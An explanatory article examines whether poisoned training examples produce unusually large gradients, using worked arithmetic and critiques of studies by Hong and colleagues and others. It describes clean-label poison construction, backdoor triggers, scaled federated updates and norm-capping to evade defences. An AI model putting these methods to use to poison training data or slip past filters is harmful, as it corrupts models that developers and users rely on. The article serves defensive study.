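# Large gradients as a common sign of data poisoning in neural network training

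## What is a gradient-norm outlier, and what is the claim about poisoned data?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker plants false or altered examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model makes errors that suit the attacker. This is possible because developers gather much of their data from web pages, user accounts and other unvetted sources. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks have also happened outside the laboratory. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter.

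Many defences work only against the kind of attack their designers had in mind. A more general defence needs a trait that poisoned examples share whatever the attacker's goal, and several research groups have proposed large gradients as that trait. During training, each example yields a gradient, a list of numbers that specifies how to adjust the model to reduce its error on that example. These groups report that poisoned examples tend to produce much larger gradients than clean ones. If that is right, a developer could shrink or discard unusually large gradients without knowing which attack to expect.

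### Training by gradients

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An image classifier, for instance, takes in pixels and returns a score for each possible label. A loss function compares those scores with the label in the training data and returns one number, the loss, which is small when that label scores well above the others and large when it doesn't. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss small.

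The search proceeds in steps. At each step the computer draws a small batch of examples, say 100, and calculates the loss on each. For each example it then calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The resulting vector, with one entry per parameter, is the per-example gradient. The computer averages the per-example gradients of the batch and moves the parameters a short way against that average, because the gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. With θ for the parameters, g₁ to gₘ for the gradients of a batch of m examples and η for the step size (the learning rate), the update is

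θ(new) = θ(old) − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and training usually takes many of them.

The gradient norm, or magnitude, is the Euclidean length of the gradient vector. For example, a gradient with entries 3 and −4 has norm 5. Each example in a batch of m has the same weight, 1/m, in the average, so a longer gradient moves the parameters further. In a batch of 100, a single gradient of length 99 cancels the other 99 if each has length 1 and they all point in the opposite direction.

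A gradient-norm outlier is a gradient much longer than most others at the same training step, though there is no agreed cut-off for "much longer". The comparison must be within one step because gradients generally shrink as the network learns, so a length that is ordinary in the first epoch may be extreme in the last.

### Three aims of poisoning, and clean labels

Untargeted poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. The simplest method is label flipping. For example, an attacker adds pictures of coats labeled as dresses to a clothing classifier's training set, and the classifier then confuses the two more often. Label flipping may require poisoned examples to make up a large percentage of the training set, according to NIST, which calls untargeted poisoning "availability poisoning" because the aim is to make the model unusable. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks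 with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) calls such attacks indiscriminate.

Targeted poisoning causes errors on inputs that the attacker has picked out and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour alone. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to take one particular photograph of a dog for a fish. Label flipping would do if the attacker controlled the labels, but often somebody else assigns them. The attacker can then use a clean-label poison, a slightly altered picture whose label still looks correct to a person. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe a well-known recipe for making one. Start from an ordinary fish picture b and the dog photograph t, and search for the picture x that minimises

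‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

Here f is the part of a trained network that converts a picture into internal features. The term with f pulls the features of the poison towards those of the dog, while the term with β keeps its pixels close to the original fish, so a person sees a fish labelled "fish". A network that trains on enough such pictures learns to assign that whole region of its feature space, including the dog photograph, to fish. The target can also be a group of inputs, and NIST counts attacks on an entire subpopulation as targeted poisoning.

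Backdoor poisoning makes the model misbehave whenever an input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. In an early demonstration, the trigger was a small yellow sticker. The poisoned training set contained pictures of stop signs with the sticker, labeled "speed limit". The trained classifier handled ordinary signs correctly but classified stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs. A backdoor gives the attacker more reach than a targeted attack because the same trigger works on inputs that did not exist at training time. However, the attacker must be able to add the trigger to those inputs.

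NIST describes clean-label versions of untargeted, targeted and backdoor attacks, and notes that a backdoor attacker who cannot change labels typically needs more poisoned examples.

### Corrupted data and corrupted updates

In all of these attacks, the attacker supplies examples and the developer's computer calculates the gradients, so the attacker can influence a gradient's length only indirectly. If poisoned examples have long gradients, it is because of how networks respond to them.

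In federated training, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, keep their data to themselves. A central server sends each of them the current model, each participant calculates a gradient or a longer update on its own data, and the server averages the results. A malicious participant may poison only its data and run the prescribed calculation. It can also skip the calculation and send any vector it likes, including one of any length, in an attack called model poisoning.

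If the server averages the updates of 100 participants, which divides each one by 100, an attacker who wants the full effect can multiply their update by 100 before sending it. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack that scales its update in this way until it outweighs the honest ones and in effect replaces the shared model. Later attackers capped the norm of their updates to evade defences that check it. In model poisoning, then, a large norm reflects the attacker's strategy, which the attacker can change once defenders start checking norms.

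Researchers differ on what counts as data poisoning. Hong and colleagues exclude model poisoning from their study because their attacker manipulates the training set, not the gradients. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, treat corrupted federated updates as a form of data poisoning, and most of the ten attacks they tested take place in federated training. Evidence about corrupted updates may not apply to manipulated training sets, or vice versa.

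### The claim as its proponents state it

Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that gradients computed in the presence of poison have "significantly higher magnitudes than those of clean gradients". They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they write that the norm of an individual poisoned gradient is "larger than the norm of a clean gradient on average". They say this gap varies with the intensity of the attack, but they describe both the gap and a difference in direction between poisoned and clean gradients as "common across data poisoning attacks".

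Lee and colleagues, who designed a filter called RandEigen that removes outlying gradients before averaging, limit the claim further. They credit earlier work with observing that "a common property of many such attacks" is that corrupted examples yield gradients "often much larger in magnitude than those of clean samples". In their introduction, they acknowledge that an attack might hardly bias any single training step and still reach a malicious goal, but they leave the study of such attacks to others.

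The two statements partly share an origin. Lee and colleagues do not cite Hong and colleagues, but one of the works they cite for the observation, the survey by Goldblum and colleagues, repeats Hong and colleagues' finding in its discussion of defences.

Poisoned data can have a higher average gradient norm even if most poisoned examples are not outliers. Suppose every clean gradient has norm 1, and of 100 poisoned gradients, 90 also have norm 1 and ten have norm 21. The average poisoned norm is then 3, and so is the magnitude ratio, which is the average norm for poisoned data divided by the average norm for clean data. A defence that discarded every example with a large gradient would still leave 90 of the 100 poisoned examples in the training data.

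### Three measures of "larger"

Papers that compare poisoned and clean gradients do not all calculate the same quantity. Three are in use:

- The average of the norms, (‖g₁‖ + … + ‖gₙ‖) / n. Measure each gradient's length, then average the lengths.
- The norm of the average, ‖(g₁ + … + gₙ) / n‖. Average the gradients as vectors, then measure the length of the result.
- The projection on the principal direction. Find the direction along which the gradients vary most, then measure how far each one lies from the overall mean along that direction alone.

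Only the average of the norms is direct evidence about whether individual poisoned gradients are long. Hong and colleagues used the norm of the average. They averaged the gradients of the clean and poisoned examples separately over an epoch, took the ratio of the two lengths, and treated each averaged gradient as an estimate of an individual one. The January 2024 text of *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, lists its measure as "norms of average gradient", but the July 2024 text has "average gradient norms", which, read literally, is a different quantity. Both texts report larger values for poisoned samples.

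The norm of the average gradient is at most the average of the norms, and the two are equal only when all the gradients point the same way. Otherwise the gradients partly cancel. For example, if 100 clean gradients of length 1 are mutually perpendicular, their sum has length √100 = 10 by Pythagoras, so their average has length 0.1. If 100 poisoned gradients of length 1 are identical, nothing cancels and their average has length 1. The poisoned average is 10 times as long as the clean one, even though every individual gradient has the same length. The table compares these clean gradients with this poisoned group and two others.

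| Poisoned gradients | Ratio of the averages of the norms | Ratio of the norms of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 identical, length 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 mutually perpendicular, length 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 in one direction and 50 in the opposite one, length 10 | 10 | 0 |

So the ratio between averaged gradients can be 10 either because the poisoned gradients are long or because they have ordinary lengths but point in similar directions. In the last row, every poisoned gradient is an outlier by length, but you can't tell this from the averaged gradient.

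Real gradients are neither perfectly perpendicular nor identical. For n gradients of length 1 whose average pairwise cosine is c (0 for perpendicular vectors, 1 for identical ones), the norm of the average is √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) · c). With 100 gradients in each group, a cosine of 0.1 among the clean ones gives 0.33 and a cosine of 0.9 among the poisoned ones gives 0.95. The ratio is about 2.9, even though all the individual gradients have the same length. Hong and colleagues recorded an average ratio of about 2.5 in one label-flipping experiment, but a ratio of that size doesn't by itself show that individual poisoned gradients were long. Poisoned examples plausibly produce more similar gradient directions than clean ones, since an attacker often gives many of them the same trigger or wrong label.

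Group size also distorts the ratio. Averaging 10,000 mutually perpendicular gradients of length 1 gives a vector of length 0.01, while averaging 100 of them gives one of length 0.1. With 10,000 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones, the ratio is therefore 10 even when the gradients in both groups are equally long and equally scattered. Poisoned examples are nearly always the smaller group, so this error favours the claim. Comparing equal numbers of clean and poisoned gradients would remove it.

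The averaged gradient is still worth measuring, because it is what moves the parameters. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, an algorithm for learning from partly corrupted data, reason that outliers can only have a large effect on the learned parameters if their gradients are large and also point systematically in one direction. Their algorithm looks for both properties at once by means of the projection. It first trains a model in the usual way and calculates the gradient gᵢ of every example at the learned parameters. Next it subtracts the mean gradient ḡ from each and finds the unit vector v along which the centred gradients vary most. Each example then receives the score

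τᵢ = ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)²

The algorithm removes some of the examples with the highest scores and trains again, until the scores no longer indicate excess variation.

A gradient can have a high score without being long. If we add five identical poisoned gradients of length 1 to the 100 perpendicular clean ones, in a direction perpendicular to them all, the direction of greatest variation runs from the clean mean to the poisoned gradients. Along that direction, each poisoned gradient lies about 0.96 from the overall mean and each clean one about 0.05, a factor of 20. Checking the gradients' lengths would not reveal the poisoned ones.

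It can also miss a long gradient. Suppose 100 clean gradients of length 3 lie along one line, half of them pointing each way, and a single poisoned gradient of length 6 is at right angles to that line. The clean gradients account for most of the variation, so the principal direction lies along their line. The poisoned gradient's projection onto that direction is zero, although it is twice as long as any other gradient.

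This matters for reading Lee and colleagues, who state their observation in terms of magnitude but illustrate it with plots of projections. Their image classifiers have roughly 260,000 parameters, so each gradient has that many coordinates, and projecting it onto the principal direction reduces them to one. A projection cannot be longer than the original vector, so a poisoned gradient far out in such a plot lies at least that far from the mean. The clean gradients near the centre could be just as long, with their length in directions the plot omits.

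## Why would a poisoned example produce a large gradient?

An example's gradient is large when the network's prediction is far from the example's label. Poisoned examples often have labels that conflict with the clean data, so a network that has learned the clean data well predicts those labels badly. This explains large gradients only at some stages of training. A separate argument is that the attacker needs a few examples to shift the average gradient of a large batch, which they can do only if their gradients are unusual.

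### The gradient in the last layer

In most classifiers, the earlier layers convert an input into a vector of features, h. The last layer multiplies h by a matrix of weights, W, which gives one score per class, z = Wh. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log pₐ, where a is the class on the label. Substituting the softmax formula gives

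L = log(Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) − zₐ

If the score zₖ rises slightly, the logarithm rises at the rate pₖ. The term −zₐ falls at the rate 1 if k is the labelled class and otherwise stays the same. The loss therefore changes at the rate pₖ − yₖ, where y is a vector with a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class. The weight Wₖⱼ affects only the score zₖ, at the rate hⱼ. Multiplying the two rates gives (pₖ − yₖ)hⱼ for each weight, so the gradient for the whole last layer and its norm are

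gradient = (p − y)hᵀ, norm = ‖p − y‖ · ‖h‖

The error length ‖p − y‖ is 0 for a perfect prediction and approaches √2, about 1.41, when the network is almost certain of a wrong class. The feature length ‖h‖ doesn't depend on the label.

Suppose a network with three classes predicts (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for a clean example of class one. Then p − y is (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05), which has length 0.12. If an attacker relabels the same example as class two, p − y becomes (0.90, −0.95, 0.05), which has length 1.31. The features are the same, so the gradient is about eleven times as long.

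Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, derived a general version of this comparison while designing a method for choosing which examples to label. The squared norm of the last-layer gradient is

(Σₖ pₖ² + 1 − 2pₐ) · ‖h‖²

The label affects only the term 2pₐ, so the gradient is shortest when the label is the one to which the network assigns the highest probability. An attacker who changes a label that the network predicts correctly therefore lengthens the gradient. Changing a label can also shorten the gradient, if the new label is the one the network wrongly predicted.

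A clean-label poison can have a large error too. In the fish-and-dog recipe, the attacker gives a fish picture the internal features of a dog and leaves the label "fish". A network with those features is likely to predict "dog", so its error is as large as for a flipped label. A network trained from scratch may develop different features and classify the picture as a fish, so the gradient is ordinary.

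### From the last layer to the whole network

The last layer usually holds only a small part of a network's parameters. To get the gradient for the earlier layers, the computer passes p − y backwards through the network, multiplying it by weights and by the slopes of the activation functions. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) points out that the label influences the gradient only through p − y. If the prediction matches the label exactly, the gradient is zero in every layer.

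Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, proved that the gradient norm of the whole network is at most a constant times the norm of the error term at the last layer. They argue that common methods of initialising and normalising networks make the other factors similar across examples, so the error accounts for most of the variation in gradient norm. Because this is only an upper bound, a large error does not guarantee a large gradient.

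A high loss does not always produce a large gradient. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) compared loss and gradient norm for 20,000 training samples on each of several tasks. Samples with a high gradient norm always had a high loss, but on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, some samples with a high loss had a very small gradient. The paper attributes this to the network's tanh activation function, which is almost flat at extreme values, so the error signal can fade as it travels back through the network. A mislabelled example in such a network could therefore have a small gradient.

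### When the gap opens and closes

The error length depends on the current prediction, so the gap between clean and poisoned gradients changes during training. The table shows the three-class example at three stages of training, assuming equal feature lengths. The poisoned example belongs to class one but contains a trigger and is labeled as class two.

| Stage | Prediction, clean | Prediction, poisoned | Error length, clean | Error length, poisoned |
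|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Clean data fitted | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.12 | 1.31 |
| Backdoor learned | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 0.12 | 0.02 |

At the start of training, the weights contain no information about the labels, so in theory the gradient norm, averaged over random initialisations, should not depend on them, as Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) note in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*. The norm does vary with the length of the input. *The Benefits of Over-parameterization at Initialization in Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that in a sufficiently wide network of a common type, every layer's gradient norm is initially close to the error length times the input length.

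Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, confirmed the link to input length on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Paul and colleagues had reported that gradient norms measured before training could identify the examples worth keeping. Kirsch could not reproduce this and found that a bug in the software they had used loaded a trained network instead of an untrained one. In Kirsch's runs, the norm before training was strongly correlated with the length of the input, and choosing examples by it worked no better than choosing at random. A large, bright trigger might therefore increase the gradient norm slightly from the first step, but a false label would not.

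Poisoned examples come to have larger gradients than clean ones as the network fits the clean data. Liu and colleagues proved that this happens with random label errors, for a linear classifier trained on two high-dimensional clusters of points. The entries of p − y are similar in size for all examples at first. They then shrink for the correctly labelled examples and grow for the wrongly labelled ones, until the wrongly labelled ones dominate the gradient. The formula is the same whether a label is wrong by chance or chosen by an attacker. A developer who re-trains an existing network on poisoned data skips the stage where the entries are similar in size, because that network has already fitted the clean data.

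The gap in error between poisoned and clean examples can also close again. In Liu and colleagues' theorem, the classifier eventually memorises all the wrong labels, so its errors on them disappear. A backdoor should be easier to fit than random mistakes, because a single pattern predicts the label of every poisoned example. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses a linear model in which the loss on poisoned examples tends to zero as the trigger gets stronger, while the loss on clean examples stays ordinary. Diakonikolas and colleagues also warn that after training, outliers that resemble one another often have a lower loss than the real data. A defence based only on large errors in a finished model would then remove clean examples instead of poisoned ones.

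### Feature collision and feature insertion

Hong and colleagues distinguish two ways in which poison changes what a network learns. In one, feature collision, poisoned examples have much the same features as clean ones but a conflicting label. Label flipping is the simplest case. They varied the strength of the collision by overlaying pictures of coats on pictures of dresses and keeping the label "dress", which fitted less well the more visible the coat was.

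In feature insertion, poisoned examples contain a feature that clean examples lack, and the network learns to associate it with the attacker's label. Hong and colleagues put a white square in the corner of 1% of their training pictures and labelled those pictures "coat". The square ranged from a single pixel to 14 × 14 pixels, a quarter of the picture. They say untargeted attacks rely on collisions with features that matter for most inputs, while targeted attacks combine insertion with collisions that affect only a few inputs.

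These mechanisms should also affect a gradient's direction. The last-layer formula implies that the cosine between two examples' last-layer gradients is the cosine between their error vectors times the cosine between their feature vectors. Under collision the features are nearly the same, so the cosine between the gradients is close to the cosine between the errors. In the three-class example, the clean error (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05) and the relabelled error (0.90, −0.95, 0.05) have a cosine of −0.84. The two gradients therefore point in nearly opposite directions, and a step that improves the prediction for one example worsens it for the other. As long as the network gives the two examples nearly the same features, it cannot fit both, and the example with the rarer label keeps a large error.

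Insertion should also produce large gradients that oppose the clean ones at first, because the network has not yet developed features that respond to the trigger. Until it does, a picture of a dress with a white square is effectively a mislabelled dress. Once these features exist, the feature vectors of triggered and clean pictures become less alike, and their gradients become closer to perpendicular. The network can then fit the poisoned examples without losing accuracy on the clean ones, so the poisoned gradients shrink. Under collision, the poisoned gradients should instead stay large and oppose the clean ones for as long as the conflict lasts.

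Unequal group sizes distort the ratio between averaged gradients even more once training comes to rest, because the gradients of all the examples then add up to zero. At that point the sum over the clean examples and the sum over the poisoned ones are equal in length and opposite in direction. Unless both sums are zero, dividing each by the number of examples gives

‖average poisoned gradient‖ / ‖average clean gradient‖ = number of clean examples / number of poisoned examples

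With 99 clean examples for every poisoned one, the ratio is 99 for any attack. It would also be 99 if someone compared a random 1% of a clean training set with the rest.

This may explain the ratio of 2.53 that Hong and colleagues recorded for label flipping. They used 10,800 clean and 4,320 poisoned examples, so balance alone would give 2.5. Another untargeted attack with the same numbers of examples gave 2.50. Their averages cover all of training, not only the point of rest, but the match is close enough to suggest that these ratios mostly reflect the sizes of the two groups.

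### The leverage argument

The leverage argument does not depend on how a network responds to a false label. Suppose a fraction ε of a batch is poisoned. Let c be the average of the clean gradients and q the average of the poisoned ones. The average of the whole batch is

(1 − ε)c + εq = c + ε(q − c)

The poison thus shifts the average by ε(q − c). To produce a shift of length δ, the attacker needs

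‖q − c‖ = δ/ε

If a fraction ε of the batch is poisoned, shifting the batch's average gradient by δ from the clean average requires the poisoned gradients to lie, on average, at least δ/ε from the clean average. For example, if 1% of the batch is poisoned, a shift of 0.1 requires an average distance of at least 10.

A poisoned gradient can deviate a lot without being long. Suppose every clean gradient has length 1, but they cancel so much that their average has length 0.1. If an attacker controls 1% of the batch, the poisoned gradients must have an average length of 9.9 to cancel the clean average completely, which would make them obvious outliers. If the attacker controls 10%, gradients of length 0.9, shorter than the clean ones, are enough, provided they all point against the clean average, because 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. So poisoned gradients need to be unusually long only when they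 make up a small share of the batch relative to the shift they must cause.

An attacker who can change only labels can do little to make up for having few poisoned examples. Changing a label adds 1 to one entry of p − y and subtracts 1 from another, so it changes the last-layer gradient by exactly √2 · ‖h‖, however confident the network is. Flipping a fraction ε of the labels can therefore shift the batch average in that layer by at most √2 · ε times the largest feature length ‖h‖. This fits NIST's observation that label flipping may require a large percentage of poisoned examples.

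In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) proved a similar limit for a model with only a softmax layer, trained across several machines. However many labels the attacker changes on one machine, that machine's average gradient stays within a fixed distance of the average across the honest machines. When they trained small neural networks, this distance also stayed bounded.

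An attacker who can change inputs has more options, including some that depend more on the gradient's direction than on its length. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes an attack with a single poisoned example. For a linear model, the attacker draws a random direction and places the example along it. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given clean input, so the clean gradients have almost no component along it. With high probability, any linear model without the backdoor then has a non-zero gradient in that direction, so training cannot converge until the model has learned the backdoor. The poisoned gradient only has to outweigh the clean ones along this direction and does not need to exceed them in total length.

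*TraceGuard* (2026), a method for filtering poisoned training data, is based on a version of the leverage argument that accounts for the gradient's direction as well as its size. It estimates the effect of an attack pattern from the fraction of poisoned samples that contain it and their average contribution to the attacker's objective. The attack succeeds only if the combined effect reaches a threshold. A small gradient that points toward the attacker's objective can contribute more than a large one that does not.

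### Small shifts over many steps

In the leverage argument, δ is the shift in a single training step, but an attacker usually cares only about the finished model. An attacker who can spread a shift of 0.1 over 1,000 steps needs a shift of only 0.0001 per step. With 1% of each batch poisoned, the required deviation falls from 10 to 0.01, far below the ordinary variation among clean gradients.

Such small shifts can add up because they all point the same way, while random variation partly cancels. Suppose the batch average varies randomly by about 1 along some direction from step to step, and the poison shifts it by 0.1 each time. Nobody could see the poison in one step, but over 10,000 steps it adds up to 1,000. The random variation adds up to only about 100, because the sum of independent errors typically grows with the square root of their number.

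*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) turns this idea into a theorem about federated training. If the server's method ignores which participant sent which gradient in earlier rounds, then on some problems attackers can permanently keep it from reaching the best solution. The remaining error is at least proportional to the fraction of attackers times the variance of the honest gradients, divided by the curvature of the loss. Low curvature helps the attackers because the honest gradients then only weakly counteract drift in the parameters.

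The theorem concerns model poisoning by attackers who can also see what the honest participants have calculated. Someone who only poisons data has much less control, so the theorem doesn't show that data poisoning can succeed this way. It does show that limiting the damage in each step is not enough in general. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, because their filter only keeps the bias in each step within a roughly constant multiple of the clean gradients' standard deviation along their principal direction.

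Backdoors can easily build up slowly during training, because clean examples don't contain the trigger and so do little to undo what the network learns about it. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates the trigger's effect in a trained linear classifier. Poison moves the weights along the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to the fraction of poisoned examples times the trigger's strength. A test input with the same trigger multiplies that movement by the strength again, so the effect depends on the fraction times the square of the strength. An attacker with 100 times fewer poisoned examples therefore needs a trigger only ten times as strong for the same effect.

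If the model can also learn a feature that detects the trigger, the effect depends on the fraction of poison times the fourth power of the trigger's strength, and a trigger about three times as strong is enough. Seddik and Seddik also found, in neural networks trained on three standard image datasets, that networks that learned their own features needed a weaker trigger than networks with frozen features at every fraction of poison they tried. Rarer poison must still be stronger over a whole training run, but by much less than the single-step formula δ/ε suggests.

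## What did the first comparison across attack types measure?

The claim that all kinds of poisoning share a gradient signature comes from Hong and colleagues. An earlier defence, RONI, relies on poisoned examples lowering the model's accuracy, so it can miss targeted attacks, which barely change accuracy. Hong and colleagues looked at gradients because every attack on training data has to work through them. They first studied simple poisons whose strength they could adjust, then extended the result to published attacks, mostly by argument, with measured ratios for three attacks.

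### Three experiments with pictures of clothes

The adjustable poisons were altered pictures from FashionMNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten categories. In the first experiment, Hong and colleagues trained a linear model, which has no hidden layers, to tell dresses from coats. The training set contained 5,400 clean pictures of each, plus 100 of the pictures described earlier, in which a coat is overlaid on a dress. They trained the model from scratch for 40 epochs.

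In the second experiment, they took a small neural network that had already learned all ten categories and trained it for another 20 epochs on data containing the same 100 poisons. In the third, they started from the same trained network and trained it for 20 epochs after adding the pictures with a white square, equal in number to 1% of the training set.

Attack strength depends on the blend ratio for the blended pictures and on size for the white square. Hong and colleagues varied the blend ratio up to 1.0, where the coat is most visible. They tracked the magnitude ratio and the cosine between the clean and poisoned gradients throughout training.

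| Experiment | Magnitude ratio | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Blended pictures, linear model from scratch | Above 1; steadier for stronger blends | Below zero; steadier for stronger blends |
| Blended pictures, trained network | Higher than in the linear model; rises with the blend ratio | Below zero; approaches −1 for the strongest blends |
| White square, trained network | High in the early epochs, then falls | Approaches zero by the end |

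The higher ratio in the trained network is consistent with the earlier account of errors, since that network had already fitted the clean pictures. Hong and colleagues attribute the falling ratio in the third experiment to the network learning to recognise the white square, which hardly conflicts with what it has learned about clothes.

They write that by the end of the third experiment both the ratio and the cosine "become closer to zero". A cosine near zero means the averaged gradients were nearly perpendicular. The ratio is ambiguous, because a plain ratio near zero would mean the averaged poisoned gradient had become much shorter than the clean one, while on a logarithmic scale zero means equal lengths. Either way, the sign a defender would look for was gone before training ended.

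Hong and colleagues conclude that the differences grow with the strength of the poison. The evidence is clearest in the second experiment, where the ratio rose with the blend ratio. They expected a larger white square to require larger updates, but their discussion does not compare the sizes. In their later experiments, they use "intensity" to mean the number of poisoned examples instead. The second experiment can't show the effect of that number, because it always used 100 blended pictures.

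### Averages over an epoch

The ratio compares gradients averaged over an epoch, not single ones. Hong and colleagues propose monitoring "the average ℓ2-norm of an individual gradient" as a future improvement that would need extra computation, which suggests that they had not calculated the norms of single gradients in their experiments. Hong's GitHub page lists the code as public, so other researchers could repeat the experiments and record the norm of every gradient.

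An average over an epoch also mixes gradients from different versions of the model. In the first experiment, which used batches of 300, the parameters changed about 37 times per epoch. A typical batch contained about three poisoned pictures. A defender who wants to discard outliers needs to know whether those three had longer gradients than the other 297 at that step, and the epoch average cannot show this.

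The mix of labels in each group matters too. All the blended pictures were labeled "dress", while the clean pictures were half dresses and half coats. In a linear model with one output, an example's gradient is its error times its input. The errors for dresses and coats have opposite signs, so the gradients partly cancel in the clean group and cancel less in the poisoned group.

Suppose all pictures have length 1, all dresses are identical, all coats are identical, and a dress and a coat have a cosine of 0.8. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct label for every picture, every gradient has length 0.1. The average gradient has length 0.032 over equal numbers of dresses and coats, and 0.1 over dresses alone. A group of 100 correctly labelled dresses would have a magnitude ratio of about 3.2, although it contains no poison and no long gradients.

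A comparison with such a group would show how much of the measured ratio comes from the labels. The paper's sample pictures include one with a blend ratio of 0, which is an unaltered dress with the correct label, but the discussion of the results doesn't mention this case. The pictures with the white square have the same problem, since they were all labeled "coat" while the clean pictures had ten different labels.

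The ratio rose with the blend ratio while group size and labels stayed the same, so neither can explain the rise. This result is therefore better evidence that poison changes gradients. A stronger blend makes the label more wrong, which should lengthen each gradient. It may also make the poisoned gradients more alike, which would lengthen only their average. Group size doesn't explain the fall of the ratio for the white square either. There were 100 clean pictures for every poisoned one, so the ratio would have been 100 if training had settled where the two groups' gradients cancelled out.

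### Ratios for three real attacks

Hong and colleagues also measured the ratio under three attacks from the literature. Two of them, random label flipping and a 2017 attack by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, aim to lower overall accuracy. Hong and colleagues tested these on linear models that distinguish dresses from coats. The third attack, by Shafahi and colleagues, uses the clean-label method from the fish-and-dog example. They tested a one-shot version, in which the attacker adds a single poisoned example, on Purchase-100, a collection of customers' shopping records in 100 classes.

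The last column of the table shows what the ratio would be if the clean and poisoned gradients cancelled exactly, as they do when training converges.

| Attack | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Reported ratio | Ratio if the groups cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flipping | 10,800 | 4,320 | 2.53 | 2.50 |
| Steinhardt, Koh and Liang | 10,800 | 4,320 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| One-shot clean-label attack | 10,000 | 1 | 7.46 | 10,000 |

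The agreement in the first two rows suggests that these ratios mostly reflect the sizes of the groups. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) use the same cancellation in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* to define what poison can achieve. They call a set of parameters reachable if the attacker can choose poisoned data whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at those parameters.

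If cancellation explains the ratio of 2.5, fewer poisoned examples should give a higher ratio. With 10% as many poisoned examples as clean ones, the ratio would be 10, and with 1% it would be 100. Hong and colleagues trained models at both levels, among others, but they report average ratios only for 40%. A ratio that rises as the number of poisoned examples falls would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the gap grows with that number.

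The ratios were almost the same for both attacks, even though label flipping reduced the model's accuracy by 2.8% of its original value and the Steinhardt attack reduced it by 17.8%. The ratio moved clearly away from 2.5 only when Hong and colleagues clipped the gradients during training, which changes the set of gradients that have to cancel.

For label flipping, the ratio may still be roughly right for single gradients. About 29% of the labels in this training set were false. A model that cannot distinguish them from the true ones would do best to assign a probability of about 0.71 to the true category of every picture. Its error is then 0.29 on a clean picture and 0.71 on a picture with a flipped label, so the gradient for the flipped label is about 2.5 times as long. The actual model was less accurate than this, classifying just over 80% of the clean pictures correctly, so the gap was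 probably smaller.

The Steinhardt attack produces the same ratio, but the individual gradients differ. Its poison consisted of 3,970 copies of one coat image and 350 copies of two dress images. During training, the model assigned the attacker's label to more than 90% of the poisoned examples but classified fewer than 80% of the clean ones correctly. With label flipping, it assigned the attacker's label to fewer than 30% of the poisoned examples.

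The copies of the coat make up 92% of the poison, so the model may have fitted the coat and misclassified both dress pictures. In that case, the 350 dresses would have had the largest errors, and most of the poisoned examples would have had fairly small ones. A defence that removed examples with large errors would then leave most of the poison. The accuracy figures are not conclusive, because the length of a gradient also depends on the length of the input, but they do show that a ratio of 2.5 is compatible with a model that fits the poison better than the clean data.

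Cancellation also limits what an attacker can do with few examples. Lu and colleagues show that in logistic regression, a linear model that predicts probabilities, the dot product of the model's weights with an example's gradient can't be lower than about −0.28. Suppose the attacker wants to produce weights for which this dot product averages 0.028 over the clean examples. Then the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, whatever the poisoned examples look like. Larger gradients can't make up for having fewer poisoned examples, because the loss function limits their size in the direction opposite the weights.

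Least-squares regression has no such limit, and any fraction of poisoned data can be enough if the attacker can choose extreme inputs and target values. This difference matters for the experiments with dresses and coats because Hong and colleagues call their linear model a linear regression in one place and a logistic regression in another.

### The one-shot attack

The ratio of 7.46 is an average over 50 epochs of re-training. The attacker added only one record, so the poisoned gradient in each epoch comes from that record alone. The clean gradient is still an average over 10,000 records, and averaging shortens it. A randomly chosen clean record in place of the poison would also have an expected ratio above 1, unless all the clean gradients were identical.

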